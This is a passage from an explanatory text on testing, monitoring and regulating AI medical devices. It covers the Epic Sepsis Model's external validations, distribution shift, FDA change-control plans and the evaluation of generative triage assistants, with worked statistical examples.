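Taken at face value, the committee's numbers imply that the network would have to improve by a factor of 50 million. When both figures are put in the same unit, the factor is nearly two trillion. Even for an X-ray reader that handles five images an hour, it is 250 million. The conversion makes the gap larger for any system that processes more than one image an hour.

Other corrections make the shortfall smaller. Few errors are dangerous, and on ImageNet an error may only be a confusion between two breeds of dog. A system can also combine several images, as in Pai's example, where a 10% miss rate per image is good enough if the misses are independent. The strictest rate does not apply to an X-ray reader that only moves patients up a queue and is backed up by a radiologist. How far a given network falls short depends on all these corrections, so it cannot be determined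 from the committee's two numbers alone.

Unlike conventional software, a network usually has a list of known errors that are still there at release. The infusion pump's makers have fixed the dangerous failures that testers found, or justified leaving them in, and the open question is how many the testers have not found. A few hundred images, rather than 340,000 years of testing, are enough to show that such a network misses the aviation target. The committee's practical conclusion therefore holds that designers have to build systems on the assumption that the network will be wrong fairly often.

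### How many patients a test needs

Medical targets are much looser, and testing can show that software meets some of them. Suppose the maker of the X-ray reader wants to show that it misses fewer than 1% of large collapses. By the rule of three, the software must be tested on 300 patients with a large collapse and flag every one. If 2% of the patients who come for an X-ray have a large collapse, the maker would need images from about 15,000 patients to find those 300.

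Even a good component may fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 ill patients without a miss. Allowing one miss raises the number needed to about 470 ill patients, or nearly 24,000 patients in all. Makers should fix the size of the test and the number of misses allowed before they start. Otherwise, they could keep adding patients until the result looked good enough.

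Testing subgroups separately requires far more patients. Suppose one collapse in five occurs in a patient without a chest drain, and the maker wants the same 1% bound for these patients alone. The test then needs 300 such patients with a collapse, and therefore 1,500 patients with a collapse and 75,000 patients in total. The invented test set in the previous section had 40 patients without a drain. Even if the network had flagged all 40, the rule of three would give a bound of 7.5% on the miss rate, so the test could not have confirmed that the network met the requirement to flag 95% of them.

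The maker can save time by taking known collapses from hospital archives, where gathering three hundred may take only weeks. But the known cases include only collapses that somebody diagnosed. The faint ones that radiologists overlooked are filed as normal, and the software may well miss those too.

### Why most alarms can be false

A miss rate does not measure false alarms. Doctors describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it flags, and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it does not flag. The proportion of alarms that are correct also depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the disease.

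Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10,000 patients of whom 1% are ill. Of the 100 ill patients, the test flags 90. Of the 9,900 others, it wrongly flags 10%, or 990. That makes 1,080 alarms, of which 90 are correct:

90 ÷ (90 + 990) ≈ 8%

If 1% of patients are ill, and a test correctly classifies 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy, eleven out of twelve alarms are false. At a prevalence of 10%, half the alarms from the same test would be correct, and at 50%, nine out of ten would be. Developers often test on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, so the share of correct alarms they measure will be much higher than on an ordinary ward, where fewer patients are ill.

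Raising sensitivity hardly helps. Even if the test caught all 100 ill patients, only about 9% of alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct at 1% prevalence, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99%. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, since a program that never raised an alarm would be correct for 99% of these patients.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, built a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. "External" means that people other than the developer tested the model on their own patients.

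Wong's team reviewed the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The team measured the model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model scored 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet listed 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

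With some 2,700 stays involving sepsis, chance can hardly explain a gap this large. Epic disputed the study, partly over what to count as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the study team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The team also left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. A doctor learns nothing new from an alarm at that stage, but counting it would improve the model's result. Testing more patients would have narrowed the margin of error around Epic's figure without correcting either problem.

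The Michigan result was only one of several. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external tests of the first version. Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used a formula with fixed weights, while the second trains on the hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis.

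The second version does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large American health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It also reports large differences between institutions and many alerts, of which a low proportion were correct. A model can have a high AUC even when most of its alarms are false, because AUC measures how well the model ranks patients and does not depend on how common sepsis is. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence alerts.

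### Adding evidence from outside the test

Developers usually know something about a component before they test it. It may have worked at another hospital, or come from a team with a good record. In Bayesian methods, analysts first use this knowledge to judge how probable each possible failure rate is. These probabilities are called the prior. Bayes' theorem then updates them according to how likely the test results would be at each rate.

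In a simple version, she treats the earlier evidence as worth b patients without a miss. If the component then gets through n new patients without a miss, her 95% bound on the miss rate becomes

3 ÷ (b + n)

Suppose the X-ray reader flagged 200 out of 200 large collapses at one hospital and 100 out of 100 at a second. If the analyst gives the first hospital's patients full weight, the upper bound on the miss rate at the second hospital is 1%. If she counts each of them as half a patient because the machines differ, it is 1.5%. If she ignores them, it is 3%. The bounds differ only because of her judgement of how similar the hospitals are. A hospital that had used Epic's published figures as a strong prior would have been slow to notice an AUC of 0.63.

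The stricter the target, the more the conclusion depends on the prior. To claim a miss rate below one in 10,000 after testing 300 ill patients, the analyst must set b at 29,700, so that 99% of the evidence comes from outside the test. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example for software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. An observer with almost no prior knowledge can conclude only that it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours. To conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours, the observer must already have thought the chance was even, or very nearly so, before the test began. In one version, the prior already gives a 46% chance.

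For conventional software, that prior would have to come from the development process, and there is little evidence there either. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded on all n of its past projects. For someone who knows nothing else about the method, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. The calculation also requires knowing that the ten earlier products met their targets, and for the strictest targets only a very long period of use could show that. Such a prior is even harder to justify for a new network if its training data differ from those of its predecessors, because the data determine much of its behaviour.

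Engineers can gather better evidence by running a network alongside the existing system, without letting it affect anything, and counting its errors. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, warn against combining all of these trials into one failure rate. Suppose a camera system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in dry weather and one in 20 in heavy rain, and 2% of the pedestrians it meets are in heavy rain. Its overall miss rate is about one in 500, but its miss rate in heavy rain is 25 times as high. Herd and colleagues divide the operational domain into situations, such as rain at night, and update a separate estimate for each. On an object detector for road scenes, this revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single rate had hidden. But evidence about rare situations accumulates slowly. If only one pedestrian in 10,000 appears in fog at night, the system has to meet about 3 million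 pedestrians to see 300 in those conditions.

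## Changes after approval

An infusion pump's dose limit works the same way ten years after release unless someone edits the code. An AI model that reads X-rays also performs the same calculation until someone updates it, but its miss rate can still rise because that rate also depends on the patients and images. The manufacturer measured the rate on images from a particular time. If a hospital later buys new X-ray machines or its doctors start ordering different tests, the results in the safety case may no longer reflect how the model performs.

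### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a program was trained on and the data it receives in use. In the simplest kind, the inputs change while the diseases stay the same. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) mentions a program for predicting hip fractures that relied on particular scanner models and technicians. A new scanner could change that program's prediction for a patient whose bones had not changed.

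Prevalence can also change. Suppose a network learned from winter X-rays, when 10% of patients had pneumonia, and gives a certain image a 20% risk, which is odds of 0.25. In summer only 2% of patients have pneumonia. If pneumonia and healthy lungs each look the same in both seasons, the odds for that image become

0.25 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.046

or a risk of about 4%. The network still reports 20%. Records can show a similar change without any change in health. Finlayson and colleagues note that documented sepsis diagnoses rose because American hospitals were paid differently for sepsis than for other causes of death.

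In the third kind, the same inputs come to predict a different outcome. Statins, drugs that prevent heart attacks, made older models of heart risk inaccurate. A patient today may have the same age, blood pressure and smoking history as a patient in the training data but a lower risk, because he takes a statin.

The remedy depends on the kind of shift. If prevalence changes, developers can correct for it with the formula above, without changing the network. If the scanner changes, they may need new images. If treatment changes, they need data from new patients whose outcomes are known.

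### The sepsis alert that Michigan switched off

Epic's sepsis model was probably exposed to all three kinds of change in the spring of 2020. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts that April, less than four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. One of Finlayson's co-authors chaired the hospital committee responsible. Finlayson's letter attributes the excess alerts to distribution shift, since the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

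*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted a sepsis model's alerts in four health systems. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9% of inpatients triggered an alert on an average day (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after it, 21% did (1,363 of 6,634).

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. Their absence could have raised the share to 14% at most (953 alerts among 6,634 patients), and it cannot explain the 43% rise in the number of alerts. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their count supports the nurses' complaint but does not show that the model had become less accurate.

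A conventional program could have had the same problem. Many hospitals used to screen for sepsis with simple rules based on signs such as temperature and heart rate, and a new disease that causes fever would trigger those rules too. But anyone who reads such a rule can see that it depends on fever, and can ask at the start of an epidemic whether it still makes sense.

### Drift in Toronto

Smaller changes can also do damage. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records from 2010 to 2020 on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained neural networks to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, then ran them on later records to simulate use in the hospitals.

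Doctors at one hospital began ordering fewer BNP tests, which help to detect heart failure, and fewer D-dimer tests, which help to rule out blood clots. The network's AUC, which is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for guessing, fell by 0.12 for patients with lung disease. For patients with diseases of the nervous system, it fell by 0.26 after the drop in BNP tests. One possible cause is that the researchers' software filled in missing results from the patient's other days, so fewer tests meant more filled-in values. The researchers detected no shift at two other hospitals that switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, although that seems like a bigger change.

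Drift can also build up over years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on data from intensive-care patients in 2008–2010. On patients from 2017–2019, the model missed one more case among every 11 patients with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among every 89 without it.

Subasri's team could detect a shift without waiting for deaths. Their program compared the network's outputs for the latest two weeks of patients with its outputs for earlier patients, and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. This test needs many patients, so it cannot detect a single unfamiliar input. When the program found a shift, it updated the network with recent data, which improved the network's predictions during the pandemic.

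Such a program can miss the third kind of shift. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients who look the same as before, the network's inputs and outputs do not change, and only the outcomes show that its predicted death rates are now too high.

### How long it takes to notice

To measure sensitivity, a hospital needs patients with a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose a model caught 90% of ill patients at approval and now catches 80%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5% chance of suspecting a change when there is none. A standard formula gives the number of ill patients it must check:

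n = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 85.5

A hospital needs results from 86 ill patients to detect that the share of ill patients a model identifies has fallen from 90% to 80%. If 1% of patients have the disease, the hospital must examine about 8,600 patients to find 86 who are ill, which takes seven months at 40 patients a day. By then the model will have missed about 17 ill patients instead of nine. Smaller falls take much longer to detect. A fall from 90% to 85% requires 316 ill patients, or about 31,600 patients in all.

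Ten hospitals that pool their results can collect 86 ill patients in three weeks. But if only one of them buys a new scanner and sensitivity there falls to 80%, the pooled sensitivity falls from 90% to 89%, and detecting that drop takes more than 7,000 ill patients.

Counting alarms is faster because it doesn't require diagnoses, and it would have revealed the problem with the sepsis alerts. But it would not reveal this fall in sensitivity, because at 90% specificity the count would only drop from 1,080 to 1,070 alarms per 10,000 patients.

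The true diagnosis also arrives late, and sometimes it never arrives. A radiologist may read an X-ray within hours, but a missed cancer can take years to become apparent. Doctors also tend to investigate flagged patients more closely than others. Suppose the model flags 80 of 100 ill patients, and doctors confirm all 80 but discover only 10 of the other 20. The hospital's records then show a sensitivity of 80 out of 90, or 89%, instead of the true 80%, so the fall in sensitivity barely appears in them.

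### When treatment hides the illness

A model that predicts an illness can distort the data that would show whether it works. Suppose 100 patients will develop sepsis unless someone treats them early. The model flags 90 of them, and early treatment prevents sepsis in half of those. The records now show 55 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 45, and the 45 patients in whom treatment prevented sepsis look like false alarms. The model's measured sensitivity is 82% instead of 90%, although it is working as well as before.

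The more effectively doctors treat the patients a sepsis model flags, the worse the model looks. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the model flags 90 of them. If doctors prevent sepsis in 80 of those 90, the records show only 20 cases, 10 flagged and 10 missed, so the model appears to have caught only half. If developers then retrain it on these records, it learns that patients like the 80 rarely develop sepsis. It may stop flagging such patients, who would then no longer get the early treatment that kept the 80 well.

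This problem mostly does not affect the X-ray reader, because a collapsed lung is already visible when the network reads the image, and later treatment does not change that image. The problem is harder to fix for predictions. A hospital could withhold alerts for a random group of patients and track what happens to them, but doctors who believe the alerts save lives will be reluctant to do this. It could instead record every treatment and estimate what would have happened without it, but the estimate would depend on assumptions that the records cannot confirm.

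### What the FDA proposed in January 2025

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) says that testing before release may not be enough to control the risks of a device whose performance can change afterwards. It adds that users may be slow to notice a decline if the device works with little human involvement, or if it makes a prediction and different staff see the patient later.

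Under the draft, a monitoring plan might set out how the manufacturer will collect and analyse data to detect changes in performance. The manufacturer would also watch for likely causes, including changes in patients or prevalence, shifts in the inputs, changes in how people use the device, and faults in the data supply such as missing values or duplicate records. The plan would cover corrective action and how the manufacturer will tell users what it finds.

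It makes sense to watch for the causes of a decline in a model's performance, because ill patients accumulate too slowly for a hospital to measure the decline itself quickly. For example, a hospital knows when it installs a new scanner and can check the model's outputs that week. But it will catch only the causes that someone has thought to look for.

Whether the FDA requires a plan depends on the device's route to market. The FDA may make a plan a condition of premarket approval, and after a De Novo request it may require one for that type of device. It generally does not require one for 510(k) clearance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that 159 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 took the 510(k) route and the other nine took the De Novo route. Most AI devices therefore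 take the route on which the FDA is least likely to require a plan. Their makers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a gradual fall in sensitivity may produce no single event that anyone would report.

The FDA marked the draft as not for implementation and asked for comments by 7 April 2025. Manufacturers should check whether a final version has since replaced it. Even a final version's recommendations would not be binding.

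### Why retraining is not a bug fix

When developers change one of the pump's dose limits, the trace shows which tests to repeat. Retraining a network may change every parameter, so any answer may change, including answers that were right before. Software engineers call it a regression when something that used to work fails.

A retrained model can make fewer errors overall and still miss cases that the old version found. Suppose the old version of an AI X-ray reader missed 12 of 200 large lung collapses and the new one misses eight. The new version may have found eight that the old one missed and missed four that the old one found. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would be right in eight or more of these 12 disagreements 19% of the time by chance. This is weak evidence of an improvement, and the maker should find out what the four new misses have in common. If all four are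 patients without a chest drain, whose collapses may still be untreated, the new version may be more dangerous.

When the maker retrains a network, all the earlier test results no longer apply, because they describe a different network. The maker can test the new version on the same labelled images overnight. But if it retrained because the hospitals had changed scanners, those images no longer represent current use, and it has to collect new ones.

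A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose developers test 20 retrained versions on it, none better than the original, and each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one looked better would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. In 2019, the FDA suggested an alternative for AI, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and, if the FDA authorises it, can later make the changes listed in the plan without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, which are the same in the August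 2025 edition.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that reads heart, blood-pressure and oxygen signals and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so the numbers here are invented.

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists each planned change. Here the only change is to retrain the model on more data from the same kinds of signal, so that false alarms fall significantly while sensitivity stays within five percentage points of the original 90%. The description also specifies how often updates will occur, whether a person or the software makes them, and whether every hospital gets the same version.

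The second part, the modification protocol, sets out the method in four steps:

| Step | What the manufacturer might commit to |
|---|---|
| Data management | Collect recordings from ten hospitals, have three specialists label them, and keep the test patients out of training |
| Retraining | Retrain after every 5,000 new patients, without changing the network's design |
| Performance evaluation | Require fewer false alarms, and a sensitivity that is above 85% even at the bottom of its margin of error |
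| Update | Revise the labelling, inform users, monitor the new version, and restore the old one if it does worse |

Suppose the retrained model raises far fewer false alarms and detects 356 of 400 unstable episodes, or 89%. The 95% margin of error is about three points, so the lower end of the range is 86% and the model passes. If it had detected 89 of 100, the lower end would be 83% and it would fail, even though the measured sensitivity is the same. If the model fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the problem, the manufacturer must record the failure and keep the old version in use.

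The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If they compared it only with the last version, four updates could each lose four percentage points of sensitivity and still pass, taking the device from 90% to 74%. Comparing it only with the original would allow a model that had improved to 95% to drop to 88% and still pass.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. In this example, the network might reduce false alarms by ignoring patients with irregular heartbeats. The manufacturer could guard against that by setting a separate sensitivity requirement for those patients.

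If the new version passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases it without a new application. The plan covers no other changes. If the retrained model turned out to predict instability before it starts, the manufacturer would need a new application before advertising that. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays needs a new application after training it to detect collapsed lungs as well. A manufacturer also needs a new application if it makes a planned change but departs from the protocol, for example by judging the results against a different reference standard.

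Under such a plan, the FDA reviews the test method in advance but does not review the results before the new version reaches patients. It relies on the manufacturer to follow the protocol and keep honest records, much as regulators of conventional software rely on the development process. The protocol does at least set the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

Manufacturers have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. Under its plan, the retrained version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and its makers compared it with the previous version in each subgroup of patients.

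Such plans were still uncommon in 2024. Almarie and colleagues found them in the public summaries of 28 (16.7%) of that year's 168 AI devices. The share may have risen since, because the FDA issued its guidance only that December. A manufacturer that never intends to retrain its model doesn't need a plan. But if the model drifts and has to be retrained, the manufacturer must apply for approval of the new version, and the median review for AI devices in 2024 took 162 days. In the meantime, hospitals have to switch the model off, restrict its use or accept more errors.

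## Generative models with open-ended inputs and varying outputs

The X-ray reader takes one kind of image and either flags it or doesn't. Suppose the hospital also wants a chat assistant that tells patients at home whether they need emergency care, based on symptoms they describe in their own words. This requires a generative model, a learned component that produces new text, images or actions in response to open-ended input. The assistant's maker would probably pay to use a foundation model, a large general model that another company built, and add instructions, medical reference texts and filters.

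The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for an advisory committee, lists the distinguishing features of such models. Their training data are so vast that developers typically cannot know everything in them, so the assistant's maker cannot set and check data requirements as the X-ray reader's maker did. The models can give different outputs for the same input. They also hallucinate, meaning they produce false content, which users may take for genuine.

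### Questions nobody can list

A form with 20 yes-or-no questions about symptoms can be filled in about a million (2²⁰) ways, and a computer could try them all. A 30-word message with only ten sensible choices for each word has 10³⁰ versions, and the patient's next message multiplies that number again. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA thinks there may be too many possible inputs and outputs for its usual method of extensive testing on a representative sample to be practical.

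Testing can work even when the number of possible inputs is huge. The X-ray reader can also receive more images than anyone could list, and the rule of three still applies, provided that the test cases are a fair sample of those in use. A fair sample is hard to get for a chat assistant because nobody knows before release what patients will type, and they will type different things once they learn what the assistant can do. Inputs outside the operational domain are also harder to reject. A patient who asks about a rash may add in her sixth message that her chest hurts, and no field in that message marks it as outside the domain, whereas the X-ray reader's software can reject a child's image by reading the file.

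Marking the answers is harder too. Radiologists label an X-ray once, and a program can then compare any number of networks with that label. Two good replies to a patient may hardly share a sentence, while a dangerous reply may differ from a good one only in leaving out the word "today". Someone has to read every new reply, or the maker can give the job to a second language model. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous reply 2% of the time, and the grading model catches 90% of these but also condemns 3% of the safe ones. The grading model then flags

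0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 4.7%

of the replies, and about 62% of those it flags are safe. Clinicians who check a sample of its verdicts can estimate both of its error rates and correct the figure. They would have to repeat this for each new version of the assistant, because the grading model may make different mistakes on different prose.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns every possible token a probability, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens:

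new probability of token i = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose that at one point in a reply the model assigns a 90% probability to a token that leads to "call an ambulance" and 10% to one that leads to "wait until Monday". At a temperature of 1, about one patient in ten is told to wait. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities to 0.81 and 0.01 before rescaling them, so about one patient in 80 is told to wait. At zero, the model always picks the more likely token. A tester who asks once at a temperature of 1 will probably see the right advice. She would have to ask 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the wrong advice.

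The maker chooses this variation and can switch it off by setting the temperature to zero, but commercial services often still give different replies to the same question. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds down at each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The difference is tiny, but it can decide between two tokens that are almost equally likely, and the rest of the reply may then differ, so the advice a patient gets can depend on how many other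 people are using the service at that moment.

Horace He's team asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in Queens, New York, and eight in New York City. When the team rewrote the model's operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a test on a smaller model, this fix increased the time for 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42.

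Engineers can make a language model deterministic, but its answers may still be wrong. If the model gives 60% probability to the token that leads to a mistaken "wait until Monday", setting the temperature to zero makes it give that answer every time it receives the same message, rather than just often. Patients also rarely type the same words. "My chest feels tight" and "there's a weight on my chest" are different inputs, and a tester can't be certain how the model will answer the second from its repeatable reply to the first. Repeatability still helps investigators, who can replay the conversation that came before an injury.

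### The model alone and people using it

Even a good reply helps only if the patient has mentioned the right symptoms and understands the advice. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

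| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people using the models did no better than the control group on either task. Some left out symptoms the model needed, and some did not use the model's correct suggestions. Bean's team also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, so a developer who tests an assistant only on simulated patients may miss the problem.

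All three models date from 2024, and better ones have replaced them. A newer model may narrow the gap by asking better follow-up questions, but an exam given to the model alone cannot show whether it does. The models also did poorly on their own at choosing the level of care, scoring 56.3%.

At least one newer product had the same weakness. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health service, launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. Where doctors judged the case an emergency, the service recommended less urgent care 52% of the time. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes but recommended an appointment within a day or two for some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Real users would not see the same error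 rate, because the researchers chose the cases. The 16 variations of each case are also far from independent trials, and OpenAI has updated its models since. The test still shows that a service can recognise obvious emergencies and miss others that are just as urgent.

### The FDA's two axes of risk

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate these products. On the paper's web page, the FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance, even in draft, and that it leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses.

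The FDA suggests placing each function of a device on two axes. The first is what the function does, and *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four positions on it. A function may give information without directing anyone (a score for the risk of future heart disease), give information that directs an action (a strong recommendation to seek emergency care), act under a clinician's supervision, or act entirely on its own. The second axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks lower on this axis than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

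The hospital's chat assistant would sit fairly low on the activity axis because it gives information that directs an action, but high on the harm axis because a patient wrongly told to wait could die. The FDA would also count needless trips to the emergency department as harm. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the assistant's advice less directive. The FDA would judge the assistant on whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general facts can end in instructions. Patients may also be less able than clinicians to spot a wrong answer, so the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk.

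In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a device consultant compares the axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk-management standard that makers already follow. The comparison holds only in part. Less supervision makes a wrong output more likely to reach a patient, but the activity axis does not measure how often the output is wrong, which a maker has to find out by testing.

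Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber argues that without them, two makers could place similar devices differently, and a sharp boundary would tempt makers to design to fit the boundary rather than to address the risk. Makers of conventional software can already lower their safety class by adding an outside safeguard that reduces the risk, whereas rewording "go to hospital" as "some people in your position go to hospital" might move a generative device across a boundary without reducing the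 risk.

### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

Before approval, a device would go through two kinds of evaluation. The first is benchmarking, running it on standard sets of test cases away from patients. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, describes ten elements in four groups. A maker would use those that fit the device.

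| Group | What testers would probe |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies without false reassurance or needless alarm, keeping to the device's purpose under pressure from users, admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Current guidelines, follow-up questions, dose calculations and unit conversions, clear language |
| Generalisability | Consistency over repeated runs, rephrased questions and long conversations, and across dialects, literacy levels and patient groups |
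| Devices that take actions | Planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool fails, stopping for a human before an irreversible step |

Makers would benchmark the finished product rather than the foundation model inside it because, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, instructions, reference texts, filters and the screen layout all affect how the device performs. A foundation model's training data may also have included the questions and answers from public benchmarks, so the FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep test sets secret. Experts who grade the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, and the same would apply to a language model used as a grader.

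The second evaluation, clinical confirmation, could take five forms, from least to most rigorous: tests on past patients' data, shadow deployment (running the device in a clinic while hiding its output from staff), conversations with actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and a study that follows new patients. The FDA would not always require the last. But shadow deployment could not have revealed the problem that Bean's team found, because nobody acts on the hidden output. An assistant for patients needs to be tested with ordinary people using it, and the FDA recognises that some devices should be evaluated by measuring the person and the AI together.

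The makers also need a pass mark. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". If the panel recognises 98 of 100 emergencies from patients' messages and the median clinician recognises 90, an assistant that recognises 92 would fail against the panel but pass against the median clinician. The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would get without it, which may be a long wait or no care at all. The assistant might look better by that standard, though Bean's control group, who had only their usual sources, did as well as the people with a language model.

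Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation to be verification and validation under new names. She argues that pass marks should follow from the design requirements, which come before both, and criticises the FDA for not explaining how to write these requirements for a device with varied outputs. Her objection is strong. The pump's makers could test a dose of 0.101 because a requirement set the limit at 0.1. Makers of the chat assistant could write "advise emergency care for every patient with chest pain and breathlessness" and test that. But they have no comparable requirement that defines a good conversation, so the expert graders would partly be writing the specification as they mark.

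### Accepting more uncertainty before approval

The most disputed question in the FDA's paper is whether to approve devices with less certainty about their benefits and risks if their makers monitor them more closely afterwards. Makers might rerun the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift.

Innolitics favours letting companies collect more of the evidence after sales begin, which it says would also save its clients money. A study before approval measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring also catches failures that nobody foresaw. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also welcomed the focus on monitoring. She told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

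Whether the exchange is safe depends on how quickly monitoring finds errors. Suppose the assistant's maker tested it on 300 emergencies before approval and it missed none, so its miss rate is probably below 1%, and suppose the true rate is 0.5%. After release, 1% of conversations concern an emergency, and clinicians review one conversation in 100. By the time they have reviewed 300 emergencies, the assistant has handled 30,000 in 3 million conversations and missed 150, of which the reviewers have seen one or two. Reviewing more of the conversations that mention warning signs would help, but a transcript does not show whether the patient went to hospital or what happened there.

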